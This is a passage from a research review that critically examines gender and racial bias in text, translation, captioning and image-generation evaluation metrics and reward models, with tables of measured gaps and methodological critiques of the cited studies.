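Gao and Wan therefore also tested real captions. They took two collections of image captions with human ratings, Flickr8k and Composite, and kept the cases where no reference mentioned gender and the candidate mentioned only men. They made a female version of each candidate by swapping the gendered words, so "a man in a red shirt" became "a woman in a red shirt". This gave 340 counterfactual pairs from Flickr8k and 203 from Composite.

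BLEURT scored the male version higher in 90% of the Flickr8k pairs and 97% of the Composite pairs. The differences were small, with averages of 0.339 against 0.325 in Flickr8k and 0.433 against 0.404 in Composite. MoverScore also favoured the male version, in 67% and 83% of pairs. BARTScore did so in 50% and 85%, so it showed a preference only in Composite. BERTScore favoured the male version in 59% and 56% of pairs, and its average scores for the two versions were the same to three decimals. With 203 pairs, 56% could easily occur by chance. BLEU scored the two versions equally in every pair.

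METEOR, an older metric that counts matching words, including synonyms and different forms of the same word, scored the male version higher in 45% of the Composite pairs and the female version higher in 9%. So a metric can favour one gender even if it doesn't use a language model.

Gao and Wan conclude that learned metrics are biased towards male candidates. But every pair began as a caption about a man. If many of these captions describe activities that people associate with men, the female versions go against a stereotype, and the bias may be towards the stereotype rather than towards men in general. Some of the swapped captions may also read less naturally. Starting from captions about women would separate these explanations. If BLEURT still scored the male versions higher, the bias would be towards men in general.

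Gao and Wan also tested how gender affects meta-evaluation. They swapped the gender in all the candidates and references, assumed that the human ratings would stay the same, and recalculated each metric's correlation with them. For the Flickr8k captions about men, BLEURT's Spearman correlation fell from 0.586 to 0.560 and BARTScore's from 0.528 to 0.508 (averaging over the references in both cases). BERTScore's rose from 0.496 to 0.497, and BLEU's stayed at 0.446. A metric that treated the genders alike would keep the same correlation, but these changes are small.

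The results for summaries are harder to interpret. BLEURT's correlation with ratings of factual consistency fell from 0.479 to 0.397, but the correlation of ROUGE-1, which only counts single words, with ratings of relevance also fell, from 0.753 to 0.718. Gao and Wan traced ROUGE's change to English grammar. The swap turns both "his" and "him" into "her", so "his" in a candidate and "him" in a reference match only after the swap. Some of the change in the learned metrics presumably has the same cause.

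### Sentence pairs with a neutral reference

*BERTScore is Unfair* takes its nurse pair from WinoBias, a dataset for testing whether a program can work out which noun a pronoun refers to. WinoBias records the right noun for each pronoun, so replacing the pronoun with that noun gives a neutral reference ("because the nurse needed help"). This method produced 396 pairs for gender.

For five other attributes, they used CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers. In each pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other applies it to a different group or contradicts it. They neutralised these sentences by rule, dropping the word for the group where they could, so "a black rapper" became "a rapper". Otherwise they replaced the word, for example "babies" with "people", or used a vaguer phrase, turning "because he was so tall" into "because of him". The resulting sets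 contain 179 pairs for race, 130 for socioeconomic status, 105 for religion, 71 for age and 62 for physical appearance.

The next table gives the absolute gaps on the rescaled range from 0 to 100, with the underlying language model in brackets.

| Metric | Gender | Race | Religion | Appearance | Age | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 2.35 | 2.79 |
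| METEOR | 1.08 | 2.79 | 4.08 | 3.41 | 6.03 | 5.46 |
| BERTScore (RoBERTa-large) | 6.99 | 2.59 | 4.63 | 7.94 | 8.23 | 7.40 |
| MoverScore (DistilBERT) | 13.24 | 3.35 | 9.67 | 4.94 | 7.24 | 8.59 |
| BLEURT (RemBERT) | 20.93 | 4.21 | 17.12 | 8.84 | 16.52 | 12.93 |
| PRISM | 7.13 | 1.97 | 6.79 | 7.48 | 6.69 | 4.85 |
| BARTScore (BART-large) | 9.47 | 1.67 | 4.70 | 6.38 | 3.83 | 3.47 |

The researchers summarize the gender gaps as 7 to 21 points for learned metrics and less than 1.3 for metrics that count words or characters. The 7-to-21 range covers the versions in the table but not every version they tested. BLEURT's gap is 27.08 with BERT-large and 29.97 with BERT-base, while BERTScore's is 3.75 with RoBERTa-base and BARTScore's is 3.67 with BART-base. Even so, every learned version has a larger gender gap than any metric that counts words or characters.

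They also conclude that learned metrics are generally more biased on all six attributes, but the table supports this less well. METEOR has a larger gap than BERTScore, PRISM and BARTScore on race, and a larger gap than PRISM and BARTScore on socioeconomic status.

MoverScore's internal matching shows how a gap can arise. In the nurse example, it matches "she" in the candidate mainly with "nurse" in the reference, and "he" with "the". This makes the female version appear closer in meaning to the reference.

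### Does the metric or the language model matter more?

To find the source of the bias, the researchers put different language models into the same metrics. With BERT-base, the gender gap is 8.73 for BERTScore, 11.36 for MoverScore and 29.97 for BLEURT. With BERT-large, the gaps shrink to 4.39, 6.68 and 27.08, but their order is the same. Averaged over the six attributes, BERTScore's gap stays between 5.1 and 6.3 across five language models and MoverScore's between 7.4 and 7.8, whereas BLEURT's ranges from 9.8 to 15.2. They conclude that the way a metric uses its language model affects the bias more than which model it uses.

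They suspect that BLEURT has the largest gaps because its training on human ratings adds bias to what the language model already has. This is plausible, but one of their results makes it less certain. BLEURT's gender gap is only 6.47 when it uses BERT-tiny, which has 4 million parameters instead of BERT-base's 110 million. If the ratings were the main source of the bias, this small version should have learned some of it too. The small version may be too weak to pick up such patterns, or more of the bias may come from the larger language models than they suspect.

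The gender gap in BARTScore and PRISM also depends on which probability they calculate. BARTScore's gap is 14.17 when it calculates the probability of the candidate given the reference, and 3.69 when it calculates the probability of the reference given the candidate. In the first case, the model has to assign a probability to "she" or "he" directly, while in the second, the pronoun is only part of the input and the model predicts a reference that doesn't contain it.

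### Problems with the numbers and the sentences

These gaps are hard to interpret because scores are rescaled separately in each dataset. In the gender set, every candidate is nearly identical to its reference, so a metric's scores may all lie close together. If they ran from 0.90 to 0.95, a difference of 0.01 would become 20 points. BLEURT's gap of 20.93 for gender therefore doesn't mean that the pronoun moves the score across a fifth of its normal range. It also can't be compared with the gap of 4.21 for race to conclude that BLEURT is five times as biased about gender.

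The sets are also small. If the gaps for individual pairs have a standard deviation of about 8 points, an average gap of 8 points over 62 pairs has a standard error of about 1 point, so differences of a point or two between metrics mean little. The measured bias also depends on which examples are in the test set. Orgad and Belinkov tested one classifier that guesses a person's occupation from a biography, using the original test set and a smaller one with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. On the smaller set, one measure of its gender bias fell from 2.27 to 0.35, while another rose from 1.94 to 9.15.

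The neutral references create another difficulty outside the gender set. If the reference says "people" and the candidates say "babies" and "adults", a metric might score "adults" higher because it is closer in meaning to "people". That difference would correctly reflect the meanings of the words, not an age bias. The researchers attribute the word-counting metrics' larger gaps on age and socioeconomic status to the greater wording changes in those sets.

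The source datasets have faults as well. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, checked 100 random items from each of several bias datasets against a list of possible problems. They found no problems in only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs items, and in 22% and 38% of the items in the two parts of WinoBias. One CrowS-Pairs item pairs a sentence about a Scottish horse with one about an American horse, which has little to do with prejudice. In the first sentence of another item, Vince has very little money because he is poor, and in the second, because he is rich. A good metric should score the second sentence lower because it makes no sense.

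The criticism weakens the CrowS-Pairs results more than the gender results. Many of the faults in WinoBias are grammatical errors that occur in both sentences of a pair, so they can't explain a difference between the two. A few items link the pronoun to the wrong noun, which could make the wrong candidate count as the stereotyped one and so distort the signed gap, but not the absolute gap. In CrowS-Pairs, the two sentences often differ in more than the group, or compare things that aren't alternatives, such as "poor" and "white". The 547 pairs used in *BERTScore is Unfair* are about a third of the 1,508 in CrowS-Pairs and may be cleaner than average, but the gaps for race, religion, appearance, age and socioeconomic status are still much weaker evidence than the gap for gender.

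### Translations without a reference

Quality estimation needs no reference, so testing it for gender bias doesn't require inventing a neutral wording. Zaranis and colleagues used English sentences that each had two professional translations, one feminine and one masculine, differing only in the gendered words. They tested 11 metrics. Seven were trained for the task (three versions of CometKiwi, two of xCOMET and two of MetricX 23), and four were general language models (Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o) prompted for a score from 0 to 100.

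The main dataset, MT-GenEval, contains English Wikipedia sentences translated into Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. When the English left the gender open, most of the metrics scored the masculine translation significantly higher in most of the languages. MetricX generally came closest to scoring the two equally and showed no significant difference in German. A second dataset in Spanish, French and Italian, with sentences written by linguists, gave similar results. The preference for masculine translations grew with model size among the CometKiwi versions and among the three open language models.

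In Italian, Spanish and German, every metric except MetricX and Mistral 7B also scored gender-neutral translations significantly lower than gendered ones, though the rewording may partly explain the difference.

These tests measure a preference for masculine forms, not for stereotypes. Masculine forms are more common in text, and many languages also use them for people of unknown gender, so the preference may come more from how often metrics have seen these forms than from any association between gender and occupation. Telling these causes apart requires many examples of each occupation. In *GAMBIT+*, Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier tests of quality estimation had small datasets and covered few occupations and languages. Their test set builds on English texts by Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues that mention occupations without giving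 a gender. Because *GAMBIT+* has the same texts in all its languages, researchers can compare one occupation across them, although the problems with its Icelandic pairs show that a word-for-word parallel may not exist.

### When the source gives the gender

Zaranis and colleagues then tested whether the metrics scored the correct form higher. In some sentences, a word such as "her" gives the gender. In others, only the preceding sentence does, and the researchers added it to both the source and the translation. The table shows error rates, counting ties as errors. In the last two columns, the preceding sentence is in English in both the source and the translation.

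| Metric | Errors, gender in the sentence | Error ratio, women to men | Errors on women, gender in preceding sentence | Errors on men, gender in preceding sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.70 | 25% | 32% |
| CometKiwi 23 XL | 9% | 1.18 | 26% | 30% |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 | 19% | 9% |
| xCOMET XL | 10% | 1.81 | 45% | 11% |
| xCOMET XXL | 8% | 1.32 | 32% | 7% |
| MetricX 23 L | 31% | 1.25 | 33% | 46% |
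| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 1.19 | 26% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 1.16 | 81% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 1.36 | 81% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 1.13 | 96% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 1.15 | 61% | 24% |

When the sentence itself gives the gender, most of the trained metrics are correct about nine times in ten. Ten of the 11 error ratios (women to men) are above 1, but most are only slightly above it, and some are based on very few errors. With only 300 pairs per language, CometKiwi 22's ratio of 2.5 in German could mean as few as five errors on women and two on men.

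The differences are much larger when the metric has to use the preceding sentence. xCOMET XL errs on 45% of the sentences about women and 11% of those about men. Three of the trained metrics make more errors on men, but this changes when the researchers also translate the preceding sentence. CometKiwi 22's error rate for men then falls from 32% to 10%, while its rate for women rises from 25% to 28%. Overall accuracy improves, but only because the error rate for men falls. None of these metrics were trained to use a preceding sentence, so the results apply to a use that may be common in practice but isn't the intended one.

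The study reports that CometKiwi 22, with translated context, has a women-to-men error ratio of 6.68. This figure is the average of eight ratios, one for each language, and languages with hardly any errors on men push it up. The ratio for Russian alone is 10.8. Averaging the error rates before dividing gives 28% for women and 10% for men, a ratio of 2.8, which is still a serious disparity. The same calculation lowers the ratio for xCOMET XL from 7.03 to about 4.1.

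### Ties that look like fairness

Mistral 7B looked almost perfectly fair when the gender was open, with an average feminine-to-masculine ratio of 0.9961. But in the test with a preceding sentence, it gave the right and wrong translations the same score in 85% of cases. Llama did so in 55%, Gemma in 50% and GPT-4o in 38%. These models mostly gave scores of 85, 90, 95 or 100, which makes it hard to deduct a little for one wrong ending. Zaranis and colleagues advise against using prompted models like these where gender matters.

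Most of GPT-4o's errors were also ties. It was wrong in 44% of all cases, giving both translations the same score in 38% and scoring the wrong one higher in about 6%. When it gave two different scores, it was right about nine times in ten.

Ties were more common in sentences about women than in sentences about men. GPT-4o's error rate for men was 24% including ties, so at most 24% of the sentences about men ended in a tie. For the overall tie rate to reach 38%, at least half of the sentences about women must have ended in one. GPT-4o therefore usually marked down a feminine form for a man but often gave a masculine form for a woman the same score as the correct one. The same reasoning applies to Llama and Gemma. This asymmetry fits the use of masculine forms for people in general, but here the source had made clear that the person was a woman.

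### Machine output and newer metrics

Professional translations make clean test pairs, but metrics mostly score machine output. Zaranis and colleagues therefore repeated the test on translations by Google Translate. They kept only the pairs, about half, in which both translations had the right gender and similar quality. All seven trained metrics made more errors on women than on men, with error ratios from 1.17 to 1.96. CometKiwi 23 XXL, the only metric with a ratio below 1 on the professional translations, went from 0.87 to 1.62. Its lower ratio on the professional translations may have been due to chance, since it made few errors there.

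The study also classes this metric as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other metric is better on both accuracy and bias. But CometKiwi 23 XXL had the lowest error rate of all 11 metrics, so it would have qualified however biased it was. When the gender was open, it had the strongest masculine preference of the three CometKiwi versions, so accuracy on clear sentences doesn't guarantee equal treatment on open ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025) similarly found that translation systems that handled clear cases accurately were not always as uncertain as they should be about ambiguous ones.

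Newer metrics still score masculine translations higher than feminine ones. Jang and colleagues tested two versions of MetricX 24, a prompt that asks GPT-4.1 mini to list translation errors, and two older CometKiwi versions. When gender was left open, all five metrics gave feminine translations lower average scores in all six languages. The ratio of feminine to masculine scores ranged from 0.903 for CometKiwi 23 XL in French to 0.999 for the larger MetricX 24 in Hindi. The larger MetricX 24 also scored the two almost equally in German (0.999), but not in French (0.970) or Spanish (0.980). GPT-4.1 mini's ratios were all between 0.966 and 0.975, so asking for specific errors did not make the scores equal either.

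On sentences with a clear gender, the five metrics were right 94% to 99% of the time in German but only 55% to 79% in Hindi. In Arabic, the smaller MetricX 24 was right 34% of the time, which is worse than chance, while the larger one was right 94% of the time. Jang and colleagues don't give separate figures for women and men here, so these results show where the metrics are unreliable but not whether the errors disadvantage women or men more. They also use much of the same data as Zaranis and colleagues, so any quirks of those sentences would affect both studies.

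### What happens when people use the scores

Zaranis and colleagues tested how filtering by score affects training data by applying CometKiwi 23 XXL to English–Italian pairs in which the source did not specify gender. A threshold of 0.8, which they describe as typical, kept 75% of the masculine translations and 63% of the feminine ones.

The effect is substantial. Feminine translations were about one and a half times as likely to be discarded as equally good masculine ones (37% against 25%). At those rates, filtering would reduce the feminine share of translations from 50% to about 46%, or from 20% to about 17%. A modest difference in scores can have this effect when many translations score close to the threshold. But the result comes from one metric and one language pair, and a different threshold would give different figures.

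The effect on reranking was much smaller. The researchers used TowerInstruct, a translation model, to produce 50 candidate translations of each sentence in six languages, then used a metric to choose the best. They measured gender imbalance as the number of translations containing the feminine words minus the number containing the masculine ones. Without reranking, TowerInstruct's output already had an imbalance of −45.67, strongly towards the masculine. Reranking with CometKiwi 22 changed it to −46.84, and reranking with CometKiwi 23 XXL changed it to −43.47.

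Zaranis and colleagues say the first change amplifies bias and the second improves fairness. But the changes are only about 3% and 5% of the original imbalance, and the study's significance tests don't cover them. The comparison is also flawed, because the ordinary output comes from always taking the most probable next word, while the 50 candidates come from random sampling. That difference may change the share of feminine forms before any metric is applied. A random choice among the 50 would have been a better baseline.

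CometKiwi 23 XXL has the stronger masculine preference in the test with pairs, yet reranking with it produced the smaller imbalance. In reranking, the candidates differ in many ways besides gender, and a metric can select a feminine translation only if the model has produced one. Most of the imbalance came from TowerInstruct, and reranking with either metric changed it little.

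## Tests of image and captioning metrics

A photograph usually shows the person's gender, so a test of a captioning metric can compare a correct caption with a wrong one. Qiu and colleagues built such a test from 92,049 photographs covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects. They searched the web for phrases such as "a woman who is a dentist", added pictures from two existing collections, and removed by hand those that didn't fit. Each photograph has a correct caption and a wrong one that swaps "man" and "woman". For each profession, activity or object, they compared how often a metric scored the correct caption above the wrong one in photographs of women and in photographs of men.

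### Right and wrong captions

CLIPScore's accuracy differed significantly between women and men for 51.76% of the professions, 61.54% of the activities and 51.28% of the objects. The overall figure of 54.86% is the average of these three percentages. If CLIPScore were equally accurate for both genders, a test at p < 0.05 would flag only about 5% of the concepts, so chance can't explain the result.

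Some concepts have far more photographs of one gender than of the other, so Qiu and colleagues repeated the analysis without the most unbalanced ones. The overall share fell to 50.86%, but part of this fall looks like an arithmetic error. The new figure for activities, 53.85%, is 28 out of 52. Removing four activities leaves only 48, which would make the share 58%. The result for objects shows the same pattern. The finding is therefore probably more robust than the repeated analysis suggests.

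BLEU, CIDEr and the other word-matching metrics showed no bias on any concept, but this test could not have revealed any. The reference for a woman dentist is "a photo of a woman who is a dentist", so the caption with the wrong gender always matches one word fewer. If the reference had left out the gender, these metrics would have had no basis for scoring one caption above the other.

The direction of CLIPScore's bias is less clear than its existence. Some individual examples fit gender stereotypes. For a photograph of a male nurse, the correct caption scores 0.67 and one that says "woman" scores 0.71. For a female chef, the correct caption scores 0.61 and the wrong one 0.63. But nurses are not among the professions with a significant difference. The appendix lists 69 concepts on which CLIPScore was more accurate for women and 32 on which it was more accurate for men. The 69 include makeup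 artists, secretaries and necklaces, but also surgeons, soldiers, judges, guns, cigars and beer.

CLIPScore would produce this pattern if it gave higher scores to captions containing the word "woman", because it would then make fewer errors on photographs of women and more on photographs of men. CLIP may have learned to favor the word from web captions, if people mention a surgeon's gender mainly when she is a woman. The photographs could also be responsible, since those of women and of men come from separate searches and may differ in how clearly they show the person. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) argues more generally that such spurious features distort tests of gender bias. The test therefore shows that CLIPScore's error rate differs between women and men, but it is weaker evidence that CLIPScore prefers stereotypes.

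### From a biased score to a biased captioner

Qiu and colleagues next tested whether CLIPScore could tell a captioning model that makes gender errors from one that doesn't. They captioned their photographs with FIBER, which got the gender wrong in 6.3% of its captions. They then made a corrected set by swapping "man" and "woman" wherever FIBER had made a mistake.

CLIPScore gave both sets of captions an average of 66.2 (scores are multiplied by 100) and scored the uncorrected caption higher in 53.7% of comparisons. That share was 54.8% for professions and 55.9% for activities, but only 39.7% for objects. On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, CLIPScore averaged 76.3 for the uncorrected captions and 76.2 for the corrected ones, while CIDEr rose from 132.2 to 147.0.

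These comparisons are hard because the two versions differ only where FIBER got the gender wrong, and the gender is probably hard to see in many of those photographs. A metric could do well on ordinary photographs and still do little better than chance on these. But someone choosing between captioners needs a metric that detects these errors.

*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) found the same insensitivity in tests of six newer models that received example captions in their prompts. Changing the examples shifted the models' gender bias substantially, but CLIPScore, which averaged between 25 and 35, never changed by more than 0.67 points.

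In the last experiment, the researchers trained FIBER with CLIPScore as the reward. On their photographs, its CLIPScore rose from 69.7 to 72.7, and its gender error rate rose from 6.3% to 6.8%. The confidence intervals for the error rates (6.07% to 6.52% and 6.58% to 7.03%) don't overlap, so the increase is probably real, but it amounts to one extra error in 200 captions. The share of concepts on which FIBER made significantly more errors for one gender also rose, from 58.6% to 61.3%.

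On COCO, the error rate rose from 1.4% to 1.6%. The paper's text calls this increase significant, but its table doesn't mark it as significant, and the intervals (0.92% to 1.88% and 1.12% to 2.08%) overlap heavily. Their width suggests a sample of about 2,300 photographs, so the increase would be about five captions. Training on CIDEr instead lowered the error rate to 1.2%, and training on the sum of CIDEr and CLIPScore lowered it to 1.3%, but these differences are no larger.

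A reward that gives little weight to the correct gender and a lot to other details could also increase gender errors, even if it doesn't favour one gender. The experiment shows that optimising CLIPScore can make captions less accurate about gender, but it is weaker evidence that CLIPScore's own bias is the cause.

### The same prompt with different faces

Tests of metrics for image generators keep the prompt fixed and vary the picture. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of generated pictures that differ mainly in the person's race or gender. The sets came from three datasets: CausalFace, which contains only faces; SocialCounterfactuals, which shows people at work; and PAIRS, which covers various professions and surroundings. The prompts name an occupation or a trait, as in "A photo of a nurse" or "A photo of an honest person", and leave race and gender open, so the right standard is invariance,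 meaning that neither should change the score.

They tested PickScore, ImageReward, CLIP, HPS (another model trained on human preferences) and VQAScore, which asks a question-answering model whether the picture shows the text and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. For each prompt, they fitted a regression:

score ≈ β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender)

The scores are in standard deviations. β₁ measures the effect of race, β₂ the effect of gender, and β₃ whether the effect of gender depends on race. For example, suppose White men average 0, White women 0.3 and Black men −0.2. If the two effects added up, Black women would average 0.1. If they actually average −0.4, β₃ is −0.5. Comparing women with men and Black people with White people separately could miss this penalty.

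Prompts that named an occupation produced the largest gender differences, accounting for an average of 27.4 of each model's top 30. Women's faces tended to score higher for occupations in which most US workers are women, and men's faces for those in which most are men. However, men's faces still scored higher for a substantial number of mostly female occupations, while women's faces did not score higher for mostly male ones.

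The user of an image generator already knows what the picture is for and wants to know how good it is, so guessing the person's job doesn't help. Such scores could still be good guesses. A bare face gives almost no evidence of a person's job, and since most nurses are women, a woman's face is slightly more likely to belong to a nurse. This explains why the effects were weaker in SocialCounterfactuals, where uniforms and backgrounds show the occupation. Pictures generated for "a nurse" usually contain such clues too, so the results for bare faces probably overstate the bias in normal use.

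For race, the researchers ranked the pictures within each matched set and averaged the ranks. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for prompts such as "dishonest". This is a general preference, like that of the male-favouring metric in the invented example. VQAScore ranked pictures of White people highest for positive words but much lower for negative ones, which is closer to stereotyping. CLIP generally ranked pictures of Black people lowest.

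Ranks don't show how large the differences are. A model that always scored White faces 0.001 higher would rank them first every time, which would matter in best-of-N selection but would barely change an average score.

### Steering pictures by their scores

Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested what happens when generated images are optimized for these scores. They used generators that turn random noise into a picture in one step, and adjusted the noise 100 times to raise the score.

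To see whether optimisation changed people's apparent race, the researchers needed pictures of different groups that all came from neutral prompts. Generators seldom produce such variety by themselves, so the researchers searched for noise that would produce, for example, an Asian woman from the prompt for "a doctor", and started the optimisation there. Optimising for ImageReward made 76.1% of the non-White people appear White, compared with 89.2% for HPS and 36.2% for CLIP. White people nearly always stayed White. Optimising for ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men.

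Noise found by such a search may be fragile. If the generator usually draws White doctors, almost any disturbance might bring one back, whatever the reward. To allow for this, the study included a baseline reward called incompression, which was not trained on data and depends only on the amount of fine detail in a picture. Drift that also occurred with this reward could not be attributed to human preferences. However, the baseline is hard to interpret because the main text says that it rewards fine detail, while the supplement says that it penalises fine detail. The researchers also acknowledge that a preference for certain textures could itself have social effects.

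A more convincing control reverses the reward, so that the optimisation lowers the score. In this test, non-White people mostly kept their apparent race, and with HPS and ImageReward more people came to appear Black. If fragile noise were the only cause, the images would drift towards the generator's usual output whether the score was raised or lowered, so the direction of optimisation must matter.

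The differences between the rewards are less certain. The researchers multiplied HPS by 5, ImageReward by 1 and CLIP by 0.01, and the scores already had different scales. CLIP may have shifted fewer pictures partly because the optimization toward it was weaker.

The method of judging race is also a problem. The researchers averaged CLIP's vectors for real portraits of people who had stated their race and gender, and assigned each generated picture to the group with the closest average. They chose this method to avoid training a model to predict race, but CLIP was also one of the rewards, and HPS and PickScore are built on it. A version of CLIP had also guided the search for the starting noise. If CLIP associates bright lighting with White faces, for instance, a reward that brightened the pictures could appear to change people's race. The paper's examples do show visible changes, but they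 can't confirm a figure such as 89.2%, which human raters or a classifier unrelated to CLIP could do.

The results on sexualised content don't depend on CLIP's judgement of race or gender, because these prompts state the gender, as in "full body photo of a female person". A separate classifier checked the pictures for sexual or otherwise unsafe content before and after optimisation. With PickScore as the reward, the share it flagged rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The proportion of bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men, which suggests that the gap isn't only due to the classifier flagging women's bodies more readily. PickScore had the strongest effect, perhaps because it was trained on anonymous users' choices, but the experiment doesn't test this.

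### Preferences in video generation

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced gender preferences from human choices to reward models and then to generated videos. They first examined two datasets of human choices between images, using pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. In HPDv2, the training data for HPSv2.0, people chose the man more often for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, the training data for PickScore, people chose the woman more often for 11 of 18. Neither count is far from even, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time.

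The reward models differ more clearly. The researchers generated 100 pictures for each combination of gender, ethnicity and activity, and scored them with prompts that didn't mention gender. On average, HPSv2.0 scored pictures of men 0.60 standard deviations higher than pictures of women, while CLIP scored them 0.07 lower. Since HPSv2.0 started from CLIP, its bias toward men must come mostly from the later training on human choices. HPSv2.1 and PickScore, which also started from CLIP, scored pictures of women slightly higher.

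The researchers then tuned a video generator with each reward. They also built two rewards of their own, one from pairs in which the man always won and one from pairs in which the woman always won. The last column of the table below gives the share of men, converted from the paper's gender scores, for prompts that name an ethnicity but no gender.

| Reward used for tuning | Lead of men over women in the reward's scores | Share of men in the videos |
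|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to prefer men | 1.53 | 98% |
| Built to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

In every case, the share of men moved in the direction of the reward's preference. The two purpose-built rewards provide the strongest evidence that the reward caused the shift, because their preference pairs differed only in which gender won. But the size of a reward's preference predicts its effect poorly. HPSv2.1 prefers women much less strongly than the reward built to prefer them, yet it lowered the share of men slightly more. A weak preference in an audit therefore doesn't guarantee a small effect in training.

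Cai and colleagues used three vision-language models, none of which served as a reward, to judge who appeared in the videos. On 400 videos, these judgments correlated with those of human annotators at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity. This makes the gender results easier to trust than results that rely on CLIP alone.

The results for ethnicity conflict with those of Abdel Magid and colleagues. HPS ranked White people highest in their study, but here HPSv2.0 gave White people the lowest scores of the seven groups. The two studies used different pictures and prompts, and possibly different versions of HPS, so neither ranking is necessarily a fixed property of the model.

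### Which pictures count as beautiful

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores how attractive a picture is, roughly on a scale from 1 to 10, without considering any prompt. Its scores helped select the training images for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined the captions of about 1.2 billion web images that the predictor had scored at least 4.5. They compared these with the captions of the roughly 625,000 images in that set that scored 6.5 or more, a common threshold for high quality.

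Captions mentioning women were more common above the filter's threshold than chance would predict, and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. The words "woman" and "women" appeared in 15,706 captions above the threshold, "gay" in 102, "lesbian" in 20 and "non-binary" in none. These counts don't show how the filter would score two otherwise similar pictures. Photographs with "woman" in the caption may more often be professional portraits, for example, and captions leave out a lot about the people they describe.

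The researchers also used the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze", but the department with the lowest median score was Greek and Roman art, which is central to the Western tradition. Many of the museum's low-scoring works are objects such as vases and statues, and the predictor gives higher scores to flat, realistic pictures. In a separate collection of mostly Western paintings, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, reached 6.5, but only one of 762 by Picasso did. A preference for realism can therefore produce much of the cultural difference, though it still excludes traditions that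 don't prioritise realism.

To explain the predictor's preference for realistic photographs, Taylor and colleagues traced its training data. About 60% of the images came from an English-language photography contest, where each received an average of about 210 ratings. Another 34% were AI-generated images rated by 294 enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom gave 87.4% of the ratings. The rest were pictures of logos, rated by 18 volunteers. The predictor's developer said he weighted the three sources equally because the results suited his own taste. This history makes the preference unsurprising, but it can't show how much any one source contributed.

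### Can two pictures differ only in race?

A counterfactual pair of sentences may differ by one word, but changing a person's race in a picture changes the face, the hair and the way light falls on the skin. Abdel Magid and colleagues say their matched pictures also differ in earrings, facial hair and small background details. Attractiveness could matter too, since *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) found that it strongly affects reward model scores. There is no agreement on what the same person would look like as a member of another race.

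The quality of the pictures may also differ between groups. A generator trained mostly on White faces may produce less convincing pictures of other faces, and a fair metric would correctly score those pictures lower. An auditor would then mistake the generator's flaw for bias in the metric.

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tried to avoid these problems by making the skin in a single picture lighter or darker in small steps and leaving everything else unchanged. On 54 generated pictures, the LAION predictor clearly preferred darker skin. When it chose the best of four versions, its choices were 26.1 degrees darker than random ones on a scale dermatologists use for skin tone, a difference of about one of the six standard skin types. On 210 real photographs, the difference was only 0.2 degrees and not significant.

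The predictor scored the real photographs highest when the skin tone was close to the original, and lower when the skin was made lighter or darker. Changing the brightness of everything except the skin lowered the score by about as much, so the drop came mostly from the editing, not from skin tone. In a test that compared original photographs of one group with edited photographs of another, this effect would look like bias.

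Xu argues that audits using only generated pictures can get the direction and size of a bias wrong. But skin lightness is only one part of how people perceive race, and he says his results neither confirm nor refute those of Abdel Magid and colleagues. A model's scores could be unaffected by small changes in lightness and still differ between Black and White faces.

The designs give up different kinds of control:

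| Study | What stays the same | What else may affect the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | The photograph, while one word of the caption changes | Photographs of women and men differ |
| Abdel Magid and colleagues | The prompt and most of the scene | Hair, jewellery, background, quality of the generated faces |
| Cai and colleagues | The activity and setting described in the prompt | Pose, lighting and composition |
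| Xu | Everything except skin lightness | Traces of editing |
| Taylor and colleagues | The metric and the threshold | Any difference between the pictures |

Tests with tighter controls tend to resemble a metric's normal use less. Xu's edits can isolate the effect of skin lightness, but nobody chooses between such edited versions in practice. Taylor and colleagues measured what a real filter kept, but they can't isolate the reason. Cai and colleagues tuned a generator with rewards built to have opposite preferences. This avoids the need for perfectly matched pairs and shows what a bias can do, but it doesn't show whether an existing metric has that bias.

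### What a Fréchet distance notices

Scores for whole sets of images need a different test, because no single picture has a score. The usual metric, the Fréchet Inception Distance, turns every picture into a list of features with a model called Inception, which learned to recognise everyday objects. It then compares the means (μ) and covariances (Σ) of the features of the real and generated sets:

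FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Lower values are better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

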